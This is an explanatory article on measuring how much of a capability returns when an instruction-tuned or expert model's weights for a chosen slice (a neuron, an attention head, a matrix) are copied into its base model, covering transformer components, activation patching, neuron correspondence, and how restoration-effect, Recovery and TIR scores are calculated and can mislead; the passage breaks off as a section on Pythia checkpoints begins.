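# Measuring how much of a capability returns when an expert model's parameters are transplanted into its base model

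## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

Developers make an instruction-tuned language model by training a base model further to carry out users' requests. If a user asks for an answer written entirely in capital letters, the tuned model will usually comply, but the base model often will not. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such pairs on six formatting instructions, including this one, and the base models often scored close to zero under strict automatic checking.

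Both models have the same architecture, meaning the same parts connected in the same way. They differ only in the numbers stored in those parts, so the difference in ability has to come from numbers that the further training changed. To find out which of these numbers matter and how much each contributes, researchers copy a small set of them from the instruction-tuned model into the base model, leave the rest of the base model alone, and measure how much of the missing ability returns. A list of the changes would not answer this, because further training can alter billions of numbers and teaches the model much besides capital letters.

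### Parameters, activations and training

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it stores. They stay fixed once training ends and are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the prompt, so they change with the prompt.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is any later training, such as instruction tuning on requests paired with good answers, or extra training on mathematics or code. In the copying experiment, the base model receives the copied weights. It is usually a pretrained model that has had no specialised training. The expert is the base model after further training, and it shows the capability in question more strongly. Other names for the expert are fine-tuned, specialised or instruction-tuned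 model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the expert's gives the parameter difference, Δθ, which has one entry for every weight.

Both stages of training use gradients. The gradient of a quantity, such as the model's prediction error, is a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which the quantity would change if that weight changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the error and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After training, researchers can also use gradients to estimate the effect of changing a weight without changing it.

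### The residual stream, heads and neurons

The models in question are transformers, the standard design for language models. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small openly released model from Meta on which Sun and colleagues did most of their work, the list has 3,072 entries. It begins as a stored list for that token, the embedding, and every layer then adds to it twice:

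state after attention = state before the layer + output of the attention heads

state after the layer = state after attention + output of the MLP

This running sum is the residual stream. Each part of a layer takes a rescaled copy of the sum so far, computes something from it and adds the result to the sum. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, so the final state is the embedding plus 56 additions, each of which is itself a sum over smaller components. This makes it convenient to assign credit, because each component's direct contribution is a separate term. But later components use the sum as input, so changing an early term also changes what they compute.

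Attention heads move information between tokens. A head has four matrices of weights. The query matrix turns the state at the current token into a query vector, and the key and value matrices turn the state at each available token (the current one and those before it) into a key vector and a value vector. The head multiplies the query with each key to get a matching score, converts the scores into positive proportions that sum to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions. In symbols, with Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values, d for the length of a query vector and M for a mask that blocks out later tokens:

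head output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

The output matrix then converts this result into a vector of the residual stream's width, which the model adds to the stream. In this way, a head could carry information from the words "in capital letters" in the prompt to the position where the model is writing the answer. In some models, heads share some of these matrices. Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads per layer but only 8 sets of key and value matrices, so three heads share each set.

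The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and consists of many neurons. The Llama models use a variant called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has three lists of weights: a gate column, an up column and a down row. The neuron multiplies the incoming state by the gate column, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one number. It does the same with the up column. The gate number then passes through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The result times the up number is the neuron's activation. For example, if the gate number is 2 and the up number is 3, SiLU turns the 2 into about 1.76 and the activation is about 5.3. If the gate number were −6 instead, the activation would be about −0.04. The model multiplies the down row by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.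 The gate and up columns thus determine when and how strongly the neuron is active, and the down row determines what it adds to the residual stream.

According to the dimensions that Sun and colleagues list, Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads and 229,376 neurons, and the older, larger Llama-2-13B has 1,600 heads and 552,960 neurons. Each neuron in the smaller model has 9,216 weights, and all its neurons together have a little over two billion.

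After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Llama-3.2-3B has about 128,000 tokens. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next, and the difference between two logits shows how much more likely one token is than the other.

### Activation patching, and what it leaves open

Researchers usually find out which components matter for a behaviour by activation patching, which overwrites activations and leaves the weights unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the logit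 for "Rome" rises relative to the logit for "Paris", the saved activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry that information.

The copying can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. The first direction tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give quite different answers. The choice of prompts also affects which components patching picks out. If the second prompt were "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching would pick out the components that deal with the language of the sentence, since the landmark is the same in both prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt could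 also lead to different conclusions about the same model.

A common score for a patch is the share of the distance between the corrupted and clean runs that it recovers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how language models count characters in words, uses this score and keeps only prompt pairs whose distance exceeds 0.5 on its performance measure. A smaller distance would leave little to restore. The transplant experiment measures the same kind of fraction, with two models in place of two prompts.

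Activation patching in this form can't directly answer the question about capital letters, because it compares two prompts run on the same weights and the question concerns two models. One can get around this by giving both models the same prompt and copying an activation from the expert's run into the base model's run, but a second problem remains.

A late component can look decisive because it passes on a signal that earlier components made. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". When they restore clean activations one at a time, only restoring the neuron's activation brings the answer back. That activation already includes the head's contribution, because it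 comes from a run in which all earlier activations were clean too.

Now suppose that the base model cannot complete the phrase, and that further training changed only the head. Copying the neuron's activation from the expert into the base model would still restore "Prize" in full, even though the neuron's weights are identical in the two models. Activation patching would have found where the signal takes effect, which is useful to know, but not where training changed the weights to produce it. Sun and colleagues give this difference as their reason for intervening on weights instead of activations.

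### The transplant experiment

The experiment has four steps.

1. Choose a pair of models, a base model and an expert trained from it.
2. Choose a parameter slice, the exact set of weights to copy. It might be the three lists of weights that belong to one neuron.
3. Copy the expert's values for that slice into the base model and leave every other weight unchanged. This is the transplant; some authors call it grafting or weight patching.
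4. Give the same prompts to the base model, the expert and the transplanted model, and calculate how much of the gap between the first two the transplant has closed.

The fourth step needs a readout, which is a quantity used to judge whether the capability is present. In a hypothetical example, the readout is the proportion of answers written correctly in capitals. The base model scores 20% and the expert 80%, a gap of 60 percentage points. The restoration effect is the fraction of this gap that the transplant closes. If the base model scores 50% after the transplant, it has gained 30 of the 60 points, so the restoration effect is 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that the copied weights made no difference, and a value of 1 that they brought the base model up to the expert's level.

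This procedure gives the right answer in the altered Nobel example. Copying the neuron's weights changes nothing, since they were already the same in both models, and copying the head's weights restores the completion. Unlike in activation patching, a transplanted component receives its input from the base model's own earlier layers, so nothing the expert's earlier layers compute can count towards the component's score.

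### Forerunners

Two older experiments mixed parts of trained image classifiers in a similar way. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network to the values it had before training, or at some point during it, and tested the network without retraining. This is close to a transplant in reverse, with the untrained network as the base model. Resetting any one of the "critical" layers reduced accuracy to chance, while resetting an "ambient" layer hardly mattered. In a 152-layer network on the CIFAR-10 image set, resetting a single block of layers raised the error rate from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. Resetting all the ambient layers together did harm performance, though, and in a small network, how far a layer's weights had moved in training did not obviously predict whether it was critical. The second experiment used model stitching,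 which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015 and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) developed further in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. The 2021 paper joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another and found that networks trained from different random starting points could be combined with little loss of accuracy. Lower layers trained on more data even improved a weaker network. But the join needed a small trained layer in between, because separately trained networks may hold the same features in a different order, in which case connecting them directly fails.

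An expert and its base model largely avoid this obstacle. The expert started as a copy of the base model, so each neuron in one has an obvious counterpart in the other, and a researcher can copy weights across without a connecting layer. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) compare their method, model grafting, with stitching, which joins whole layers. Grafting can copy any subset of individual weights. In RoBERTa-base, an earlier and much smaller language model, they copied fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned weights per task, about 0.01% of the total. In their main setting, the grafted models kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy with no further training. The share of the gap closed can be lower than this share of the expert's accuracy, because the base model may already get some of the answers right.

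## What is transplanted: choosing and cutting a parameter slice

A transplanted slice can range from a single weight to a whole layer. Whatever the slice's size, its weights take the expert's values, and all other weights keep the base model's.

Panigrahi and colleagues write this rule with a graft mask, γ, which has one entry per weight: 1 for the weights in the slice and 0 for the rest. If "base" and "expert" stand for the two models' full lists of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, then

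new = γ ⊙ expert + (1 − γ) ⊙ base

Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms that contain γ gives

new = base + γ ⊙ (expert − base) = base + γ ⊙ Δθ

Copying the expert's values into a slice is the same as adding the parameter difference, Δθ, there and nowhere else. Suppose that three weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 1.10 in the base model and 0.53, −0.20 and 0.90 in the expert, so that Δθ is 0.03, 0 and −0.20. The mask 1, 1, 0 selects the first two weights, so the transplanted model has 0.53, −0.20 and 1.10. Copying the second weight has no effect because training did not change it. The size of a slice is therefore an upper limit on the number of weights that a transplant changes.

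The same equation covers the reverse transplant, in which the researcher puts the base model's values for a slice into the expert. Subtracting γ ⊙ Δθ from the expert leaves base + (1 − γ) ⊙ Δθ, the same model that results from transplanting everything except the slice into the base. The forward transplant tests the slice's changes alone, while the reverse tests all the other changes without them, so there is no reason to expect the capability gained in the first to equal the capability lost in the second.

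The weights outside the slice keep their pretrained values. Panigrahi and colleagues also tried setting them to zero, as pruning methods do to find a small working network inside a large one. Without retraining, the model failed at the task even when they kept 90% of the weights. Their transplants of fewer than 8,500 weights succeeded because the rest of RoBERTa was still in place. A successful transplant therefore shows what a slice adds to one particular base model, but doesn't show that the slice could do the task by itself.

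### From single weights to whole layers

The table gives the sizes of the usual slices in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of width 3,072. Each layer has 24 heads and 8,192 neurons. A module here means all the attention weights or all the MLP weights of one layer. The counts follow from the dimensions Sun and colleagues list and exclude the small number of weights that rescale the residual stream before each module.

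| Slice | Weights in the slice | Slices of this kind in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 1 | about 3.2 billion, including the embedding table |
| MLP neuron | 9,216 | 229,376 |
| Attention head (query and output weights) | 786,432 | 672 |
| Attention module | 25,165,824 | 28 |
| MLP module | 75,497,472 | 28 |
| Layer | 100,663,296 | 28 |

Choosing individual weights gives the most freedom. But there are too many possible subsets to test them all, so Panigrahi and colleagues had to find their mask by optimisation. A scattered set of weights also doesn't correspond to a component whose function one could study. Testing every layer takes only 28 transplants in a 28-layer model, but a high score for a layer is hard to interpret because the layer contains thousands of neurons and two dozen heads, most of which may have nothing to do with the capability. This doesn't matter much for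 some purposes, such as combining experts by swapping whole layers.

Sun and colleagues work with heads and neurons because each adds its own term to the residual stream, which lets them compare the result of a transplant with that of activation patching on the same component. They say their findings depend on this choice of components. Restoring part of a capability by copying a neuron does not prove that the neuron is its final origin, and a finer cut might show that only some of the neuron's weights were needed.

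A slice can also be defined by the kind of weight. Panigrahi and colleagues tried biases, the constants that RoBERTa adds inside its layers, which make up about 0.1% of its parameters. Biases were an obvious candidate because BitFit, an existing method that fine-tunes only the biases, did about as well as full fine-tuning in their experiments. But when they copied the biases from an ordinarily fine-tuned model into the base model, the biases made a poor slice. So even if training only a certain set of weights can teach a model a task, ordinary fine-tuning may not store the task in those weights.

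### The neuron slice and its three parts

Each MLP in the model splits a neuron's weights across three matrices. The gate and up matrices each have 3,072 rows and 8,192 columns, and the down matrix has 8,192 rows and 3,072 columns. Neuron 500, for instance, consists of column 500 of the gate matrix, column 500 of the up matrix and row 500 of the down matrix. Each of these holds 3,072 weights, so the neuron has 9,216 in total.

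Sun and colleagues copy all three together because they think replacing only one would not be a coherent intervention on a neuron.

An invented example shows how strongly the parts depend on each other. Suppose that for some prompt the base model's gate column gives −2 and its up column gives 0.5, while the expert's columns would give 2 and 3 for the same input. SiLU turns −2 into about −0.24 and 2 into about 1.76. The neuron's activation is then as follows:

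- base model: −0.24 × 0.5 ≈ −0.12
- with the expert's gate column only: 1.76 × 0.5 ≈ 0.88
- with the expert's up column only: −0.24 × 3 ≈ −0.72
- with both columns: 1.76 × 3 ≈ 5.3

Copying the gate column raises the activation by about 1, and copying the up column lowers it by about 0.6. Copying both raises it by 5.4, much more than the 0.4 expected from adding their separate effects. Copying only the down row leaves the activation at −0.12, so the neuron would add the expert's direction to the residual stream very weakly and with the wrong sign.

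To test how much each part of a neuron matters, Sun and colleagues ranked neurons by the scores of their gate columns alone, up columns alone, down rows alone, or gate and up columns together, and compared each ranking with the one based on whole neurons. The gate-only and up-only rankings each picked out a substantial portion of the same neurons as the whole-neuron ranking, but the down-only ranking agreed with it much less. They then restored the neurons chosen in each way and measured how much of the behaviour came back, averaged over their six formatting tasks. Choosing neurons by gate and up together recovered the most, and up alone recovered more than gate alone.

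They conclude that locating the important neurons depends mainly on the weights that determine when a neuron is active. This is plausible, and would be expected if many of the relevant neurons are nearly silent in the base model, as in the example. But the result may also arise because instruction tuning changed the gate weights especially strongly in these models, giving them more opportunity to affect the score. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that a transplant can omit the down row, since its main finding concerns which neurons to select. Without the right down row, a neuron could activate at the right moment but add the wrong thing to the residual stream.

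### The head slice and the shared keys and values

Attention heads are harder to cut out. In Llama-3.2-3B, each layer has one query matrix, whose 3,072 columns are divided among 24 heads, 128 columns each. Head 5 uses columns 513 to 640 of this matrix and rows 513 to 640 of the output matrix, which has 3,072 rows. The head slice in *Weight Patching* consists of these two blocks, each with 3,072 × 128 = 393,216 weights, for a total of 786,432.

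The definition leaves out the key and value weights because three heads share each set of keys and values in this model, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. Copying the expert's key weights to test head 5 would also change the keys of two neighbouring heads, so any effect on the capability might come from those heads. With only the query and output weights in the slice, each transplant changes exactly one head.

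The drawback is that the slice is incomplete. Instruction tuning could, for example, change only a single value matrix, so that a head now carries the information "answer in capital letters" to the position where the model writes. The head's query and output weights would be the same in both models, so transplanting them would score exactly zero, even though the head's new value weights produce the behaviour.

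A change can also be spread over two matrices. Suppose an attention head's value and output matrices are single numbers, 2 and 3 in the base model and 3 and 4 in the expert. The head then multiplies its input by 6 in the base model and by 12 in the expert. Copying only the expert's output weight into the base model gives 2 × 4 = 8, which is a third of the change. Copying only the query weights causes a similar problem, because the expert's queries then have to match against the base model's keys.

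A low score for a head is weaker evidence than a low score for a neuron, because a neuron slice contains all of the neuron's weights, while a head slice omits the key and value weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, these number about 176 million, a quarter of all attention weights. The embedding table, with about 394 million weights, is also outside every slice. Copying all 672 heads and all 229,376 neurons would therefore not reproduce the expert exactly.

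It isn't entirely clear how far this applies to Llama-2-13B, in which every head has its own keys and values. Sun and colleagues leave keys and values out of their general definition of a slice, but they also say that they adapt the slices to each model's architecture.

In models with shared keys and values, one could instead transplant the whole group. In Llama-3.2-3B, a group slice would contain all the attention weights its three heads use, which are their query and output weights and the keys and values they share. Each slice would have 3,145,728 weights, and there would be 224 of them. This would not show which of the three heads mattered, but it could be a second step after transplanting heads separately. If a group restores much more than its heads do separately, then either the keys and values are involved or the heads work together.

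### Comparing heads with neurons

A head slice has about 85 times as many weights as a neuron slice. For each entry of the residual stream, a head slice has 2 × 128 weights and a neuron slice has 3. The ratio therefore doesn't depend on the width of the stream, and it is the same in all three Llama models that Sun and colleagues study in detail. If a head restores 4% of a gap and a neuron restores 1%, this does not show that the head matters more in general, because transplanting the head copies far more of the expert.

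Transplanting equal percentages of heads and neurons favours the neurons, because more weights are copied. In their restoration experiments, Sun and colleagues transplant between 1% and 5% of the heads or of the neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 5% of the heads is about 34 heads, with roughly 26 million weights, while 5% of the neurons is about 11,500 neurons, with roughly 106 million weights, four times as many. For Llama-3.1-8B the factor is a little over five. One of the paper's main findings is that neurons restore much more of the behaviour than heads do. Some of that difference could come from the larger number of copied weights, in addition to the keys and values missing from the head transplants.

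Dividing each score by the number of weights would not solve the problem, because it assumes that effects add up. The gate and up columns above show how badly that assumption can fail even within one neuron. A better comparison would be between transplanting one head and transplanting about 85 neurons together. Even with equal numbers of weights, the two transplants may not make equally large changes, because instruction tuning moved the MLP weights further on average than the attention weights.

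Comparisons within one kind of component avoid most of this problem. If the 34 highest-ranked heads restore more of the capability than 34 random heads do, the difference cannot come from the number of weights, which is the same in both sets. Sun and colleagues also compare the neurons selected by transplants with an equal number selected by activation patching, which controls for the number of weights in the same way.

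### When the weights of two models correspond

Transplanting parameters assumes that neuron 500 in the expert corresponds to neuron 500 in the base model. For this to hold, the two models must first have the same architecture. A neuron from Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights and does not fit into a model whose neurons have 9,216. Even an expert and its own base model can differ slightly, for example when developers add tokens to the vocabulary during specialised training and the embedding table grows. Sun and colleagues ran into this problem when they merged experts, and cut the larger tables back to the original size.

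Matching shapes are not enough, however. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can compute exactly the same thing with their neurons in different places. Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, which are never negative, and two neurons:

- Network A: neuron 1 passes on x and multiplies it by 2 on the way out. Neuron 2 passes on y and multiplies it by 5.
- Network B: neuron 1 passes on y and multiplies it by 5. Neuron 2 passes on x and multiplies it by 2.

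Networks A and B both compute 2x + 5y, but their two neurons are in opposite order: neuron 1 passes on x in A and y in B. Copying neuron 1 from B into A, with all its weights, produces a network with two neurons that pass on y and none that passes on x, so it computes 10y. For x = 10 and y = 0, the original networks give 20 and the new one gives 0. Copying a complete neuron broke the result even though A and B had the same ability. The parameter difference is also misleading here, because it is large even though training produced no difference in ability.

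Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) state in *Git Re-Basin* that, in general, reordering a layer's neurons, together with their biases, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input if the next layer's incoming weights are reordered to match. They count about 10^3498 such reorderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons. A single MLP layer of Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons, which can be arranged in more than 10^28,000 orders. Two networks that start from different random weights have practically no chance of ending up with the same order.

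To test whether two networks correspond, one can mix them. Take a proportion λ of every weight from network B and the rest from network A, and measure the error as λ goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest error along the way minus the average error of the two original networks:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. For independently trained networks the barrier is usually high. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the neurons of B so that its weights resembled those of A as closely as possible. Finding the best order is computationally infeasible in general, so they adjusted one layer at a time until nothing improved, which took between seconds and a few minutes. Reordering does not change what B computes, but it removed the barrier for a pair of residual networks (a standard design for image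 recognition) trained on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that much of the incompatibility came from the order of the neurons. On the larger ImageNet data set, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it. They also constructed a pair of networks by hand for which no reordering removes the barrier.

A shared base model makes this step largely unnecessary, because both models begin with the same order. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and colleagues examined how much shared training is needed. They trained a network up to some point, made two copies, trained these further with the data in different random orders, and mixed the results as above. According to the review *Model Merging* (2026), standard vision models reached a stable stage early in training, and copies made after that stage ended in the same connected region of low error.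 Copies made earlier could end up with a barrier between them. Starting from the same random weights is therefore not always enough, and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that it fails for larger networks in particular.

A pretrained language model has been through far more training than this early stage, so an expert and its base model should correspond well. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiments used image classifiers and continued training both copies on the same task, whereas an expert usually trains on new data with a new aim. Mixing also differs from transplanting in that it adds the same proportion of Δθ to every weight, while a transplant adds all of Δθ to a few weights and none to the others. A path without a barrier makes a transplant more likely to work, but does not prove that any given slice will.

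For a particular pair of models, researchers could use the matching procedure from *Git Re-Basin* to check whether neurons correspond by position. If the best match leaves nearly every neuron in place, then nearly every neuron's counterpart is at the same position in the other model. This check would be sensible when the expert has had very long additional training, or when the two models are successive generations that may not share a base.

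Ainsworth and colleagues also mention rescaling, which, like reordering, can change a network's weights without changing what it computes. For example, doubling a Llama neuron's up column and halving its down row leaves its output the same. Copying the whole neuron from a network rescaled this way does no harm because the two changes cancel, but copying only the up column would double the neuron's output. The head slice has the same weakness because it takes the output weights without the value weights and the query weights without the key weights. Large rescalings are unlikely in an expert trained from the base model, but smaller ones would affect the score as if they were part of the capability.

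## The restoration effect: calculating the share of the gap closed

To calculate a restoration effect, researchers measure the same readout in the base model (B), the expert (E) and the transplanted model (T):

restoration effect = (T − B) / (E − B)

The numerator is the gain from the transplant and the denominator is the gap. The formula also works for readouts where lower is better, such as prediction error, because the gain and the gap are then both negative and the signs cancel.

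The result can fall below 0 or above 1. In the earlier example of answers in capitals, where the base model scores 20% and the expert 80%, a transplanted model that scores 14% gets −0.1, which means the copied weights made the base model worse. This can happen when those weights depend on other changes in the expert that were not copied. A transplanted model that scores 86% gets 1.1, which means it did better than the expert. This could be due to chance, or the expert's training may also have done some harm that the transplant left out, such as teaching it to end every answer with a friendly remark in lower case.

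A restoration effect measures how much of the gap a slice closes by itself, not what share of the capability it holds, so the effects of separate slices need not add up to 1. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise 13 patterns in synthetic financial charts, which raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Keeping only the changes to the attention heads' value and output weights, which amounts to transplanting them into the original model, closed 0.81 of this gap, and keeping only the MLP changes closed 0.99. The two add up to 1.8 because either set of changes was nearly enough without the other.

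### Averaging over prompts

Many readouts give one value per prompt, and there are two ways to combine them. Researchers can calculate the effect for each prompt and average the results (the mean of the ratios), or they can average the gains and the gaps first and then divide (the ratio of the means):

mean of the ratios = average of [(T − B) / (E − B)]

ratio of the means = (average of T − B) / (average of E − B)

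The difference can be large. Here are two prompts with very different gaps, and the gains from transplanting an invented head and an invented neuron:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean of the ratios | Ratio of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.50 | 0.02 | | |
| Gain from the head | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Gain from the neuron | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The head closes a fifth of the gap on the first prompt and all of it on the second, so the mean of the ratios is 0.60. The ratio of the means is 0.23, because the total gain is 0.12 and the total gap is 0.52. The two averages differ because the mean of the ratios weights both prompts equally, while the ratio of the means weights each prompt by its gap, which gives the first prompt 96% of the weight.

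Both measures are valid, but they describe different things. The mean of the ratios describes what the transplant does for a typical prompt, however small the gap on that prompt. The ratio of the means is the share of the total gap that the transplant closes. The choice can also change which component looks more important. In the table, the head scores higher on one measure and the neuron on the other.

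Sun and colleagues average per-prompt ratios when they score heads and neurons, using internal similarity to the expert as the readout. For accuracy, they divide overall differences instead, for example when they measure how much of the expert's performance returns after adding a vector to the base model's internal state. Per-prompt ratios are poorly suited to accuracy because each answer is either right or wrong. The gap on one prompt can only be 1, 0 or −1, and the ratio is undefined when the gap is 0, which happens whenever both models succeed or both fail. Two restoration effects from the same paper may therefore use different averages, and readers should check which one each uses before comparing them.

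### Small and negative gaps

The restoration effect divides the gain by the gap, so a small gap magnifies any error in the gain. If a transplant shifts the readout by 0.01 for reasons unrelated to the capability, the restoration effect changes by 0.02 on a prompt with a gap of 0.50 and by 0.5 on a prompt with a gap of 0.02. A prompt with a gap of 0.001 and a gain of 0.02 has a restoration effect of 20, which would add 0.4 to the average over 50 prompts.

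Negative gaps also reverse the sign of the score. If the base model is slightly ahead of the expert on some prompt, with a gap of −0.02, a transplant that lowers the readout by 0.02 scores +1 for making the model worse, and one that raises it by the same amount scores −1. In the ratio of the means, such a prompt only subtracts a little from the total gap, so the ratio becomes unreliable only if the total gap is close to zero.

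A common remedy is to leave out prompts with small gaps, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* does in activation patching. For transplants, the filter should depend only on the base model and the expert, and researchers should set it before running any transplants. Otherwise they could choose the threshold that gives the highest score. They should also state how many prompts they removed, because the result applies only to prompts on which the expert is clearly ahead. Closing 90% of the gap on 30 prompts out of 100 is a weaker result than closing 90% on all of them.

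Sun and colleagues' formula sets no minimum gap, but they did select tasks, keeping only the six formatting instructions for which they could extract a reliable internal signal from the expert. They also report that their maps of important components had stopped changing meaningfully by about 50 prompts. This suggests that a few extreme prompts did not determine the pattern, but it is weak evidence about how precise the individual scores are.

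### Confidence intervals

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty of a ratio like this with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the restoration effect. After a few thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of results serves as a confidence interval. Each repetition must use the same drawn prompts for all three models, because the base model's score appears in both the gain and the gap.

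Liao and colleagues follow this procedure with 2,000 draws and checked that all their gaps were positive. Using 2,000 test images, they estimated that undoing one set of changes in the expert lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 7.6 points. Their intervals account only for the choice of test images, and training the expert again with a different random seed could change the result by more than they indicate. If some draws give a gap near zero, the interval for the ratio becomes extremely wide, and it is better to report the gain alone.

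Prompts that share a template are not independent. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how language models learn to choose between two names in a sentence, using many name pairs but only three or four sentence templates per experiment. In one test, replacing the outputs of certain attention heads improved their readout by 0.180. Resampling individual items gave an interval of 0.110 to 0.248, while resampling whole templates and then items within them gave 0.004 to 0.362. The wider interval is more relevant to sentences with other wording, but it is only a rough estimate because there were so few templates.

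### Recovery and the Transplantation Improvement Ratio

Besides the share of the gap, researchers commonly report a transplant's result as a share of the expert's score, T / E, or relative to the base model's score, T / B. Panigrahi and colleagues use T / E when they report that grafted models keep at least 95% of a fine-tuned model's accuracy.

*Beyond Learning* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of the gap closed and the score relative to the base. The researchers copied whole weight matrices between the models in each of two pairs. One pair was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and its successor, Phi-3.5-mini, and the other was Google's Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. They tested the models on 50 questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and repeated the test with answers limited to 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. At each limit they copied from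 the higher-scoring model in a pair to the lower-scoring one, so "expert" here only means the model that scored higher at that limit.

They selected the matrices whose outputs differed most between the two models, tried copying 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 of them, and reported the number that gave the highest accuracy. Their two measures are

Recovery = 100 × (T − B) / (E − B)

Transplantation Improvement Ratio (TIR) = T / B

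Recovery is the restoration effect expressed as a percentage and calculated from overall accuracies. TIR is 1 when the transplant changes nothing, so only a value above 1 is an improvement. Yoon and colleagues write that a positive TIR indicates an improvement, but TIR is positive whenever the transplanted model answers anything correctly.

Each question is worth two percentage points, so dividing a percentage score by two gives the number of correct answers. The last column, the share of the expert's score, is calculated from these numbers.

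| Receiving model, token limit | Before | Expert | After | Recovery | TIR | T / E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, 32 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 300% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Phi-3.5, 64 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5, 128 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 71% | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Phi-3.5, 256 | 17 | 17 | 18 | undefined | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Phi-3, 512 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Gemma instruction-tuned, 32 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1.67 | 1.00 |
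| Gemma base, 64 | 4 | 4 | 4 | undefined | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma base, 128 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 25% | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Gemma base, 256 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 20% | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Gemma base, 512 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 33% | 2.33 | 0.47 |

The measures rank the results differently. The Gemma base model with a limit of 512 tokens has the highest TIR, 2.33, because it went from 3 correct answers to 7. The expert had 15, so two thirds of the gap remained. Phi-3 with the same limit matched the expert's score, but its TIR is only 1.11 because it started with 18 correct answers. T / E, by contrast, can be high simply because the base model had little to gain. Phi-3 already had 90% of the expert's score before the transplant.

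Small baselines inflate TIR. Four more correct answers more than double a score of 3, but would raise a score of 18 by only 22%. TIR is also very sensitive to chance when the baseline is this low. If the Gemma base model had solved 2 questions before the transplant instead of 3, TIR would have been 3.5, and if it had solved 4, TIR would have been 1.75. In the same two cases, Recovery would have ranged only from 38% to 27%.

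Small gaps inflate Recovery, which explains the 300%. With a limit of 32 tokens, the expert solved one more question than Phi-3, and the transplanted model solved three more than Phi-3. If the expert had solved one additional question, Recovery would have been 150%, and if it had solved one fewer, Recovery would have been undefined. A one-question gap is too small to support Yoon and colleagues' suggestion that the copied matrices and the rest of the receiving model worked together to produce a model better than either original, though this is possible.

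It's also doubtful whether the 32-token test measures mathematical ability. The prompt asks for a step-by-step solution with the final answer in a box, and few solutions fit into 32 tokens. A model may do better here because it reaches the answer sooner. This could be why the instruction-tuned Gemma model scored lower than its base model at this limit, although it solved five times as many questions with 512 tokens.

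None of the ten results is strong evidence by itself. The largest gain was five questions. Even if that transplant corrected five wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, five changes would all go in the same direction about one time in 16 if both directions were equally likely, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Choosing the best of five transplant sizes on the same questions also inflates the reported gains. It would be better to choose the size on one set of questions and calculate Recovery on another.

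The transplanted slices are also large. Gemma-2-2B has seven matrices of this kind in each of its 26 layers, so the 64 matrices behind the TIR of 2.33 are about a third of the total. Copying that much of the expert closed only a third of the gap, which is perhaps more informative than the fact that it doubled a very low score.

### One transplant on two scales

Dahiya and Blondin transplanted a single attention head, and their result shows how much the readout matters even when the numbers are precise. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released many training checkpoints. An early checkpoint serves as the base model and the final one as the expert, so their parameters differ because of the rest of pretraining, not specialised training.

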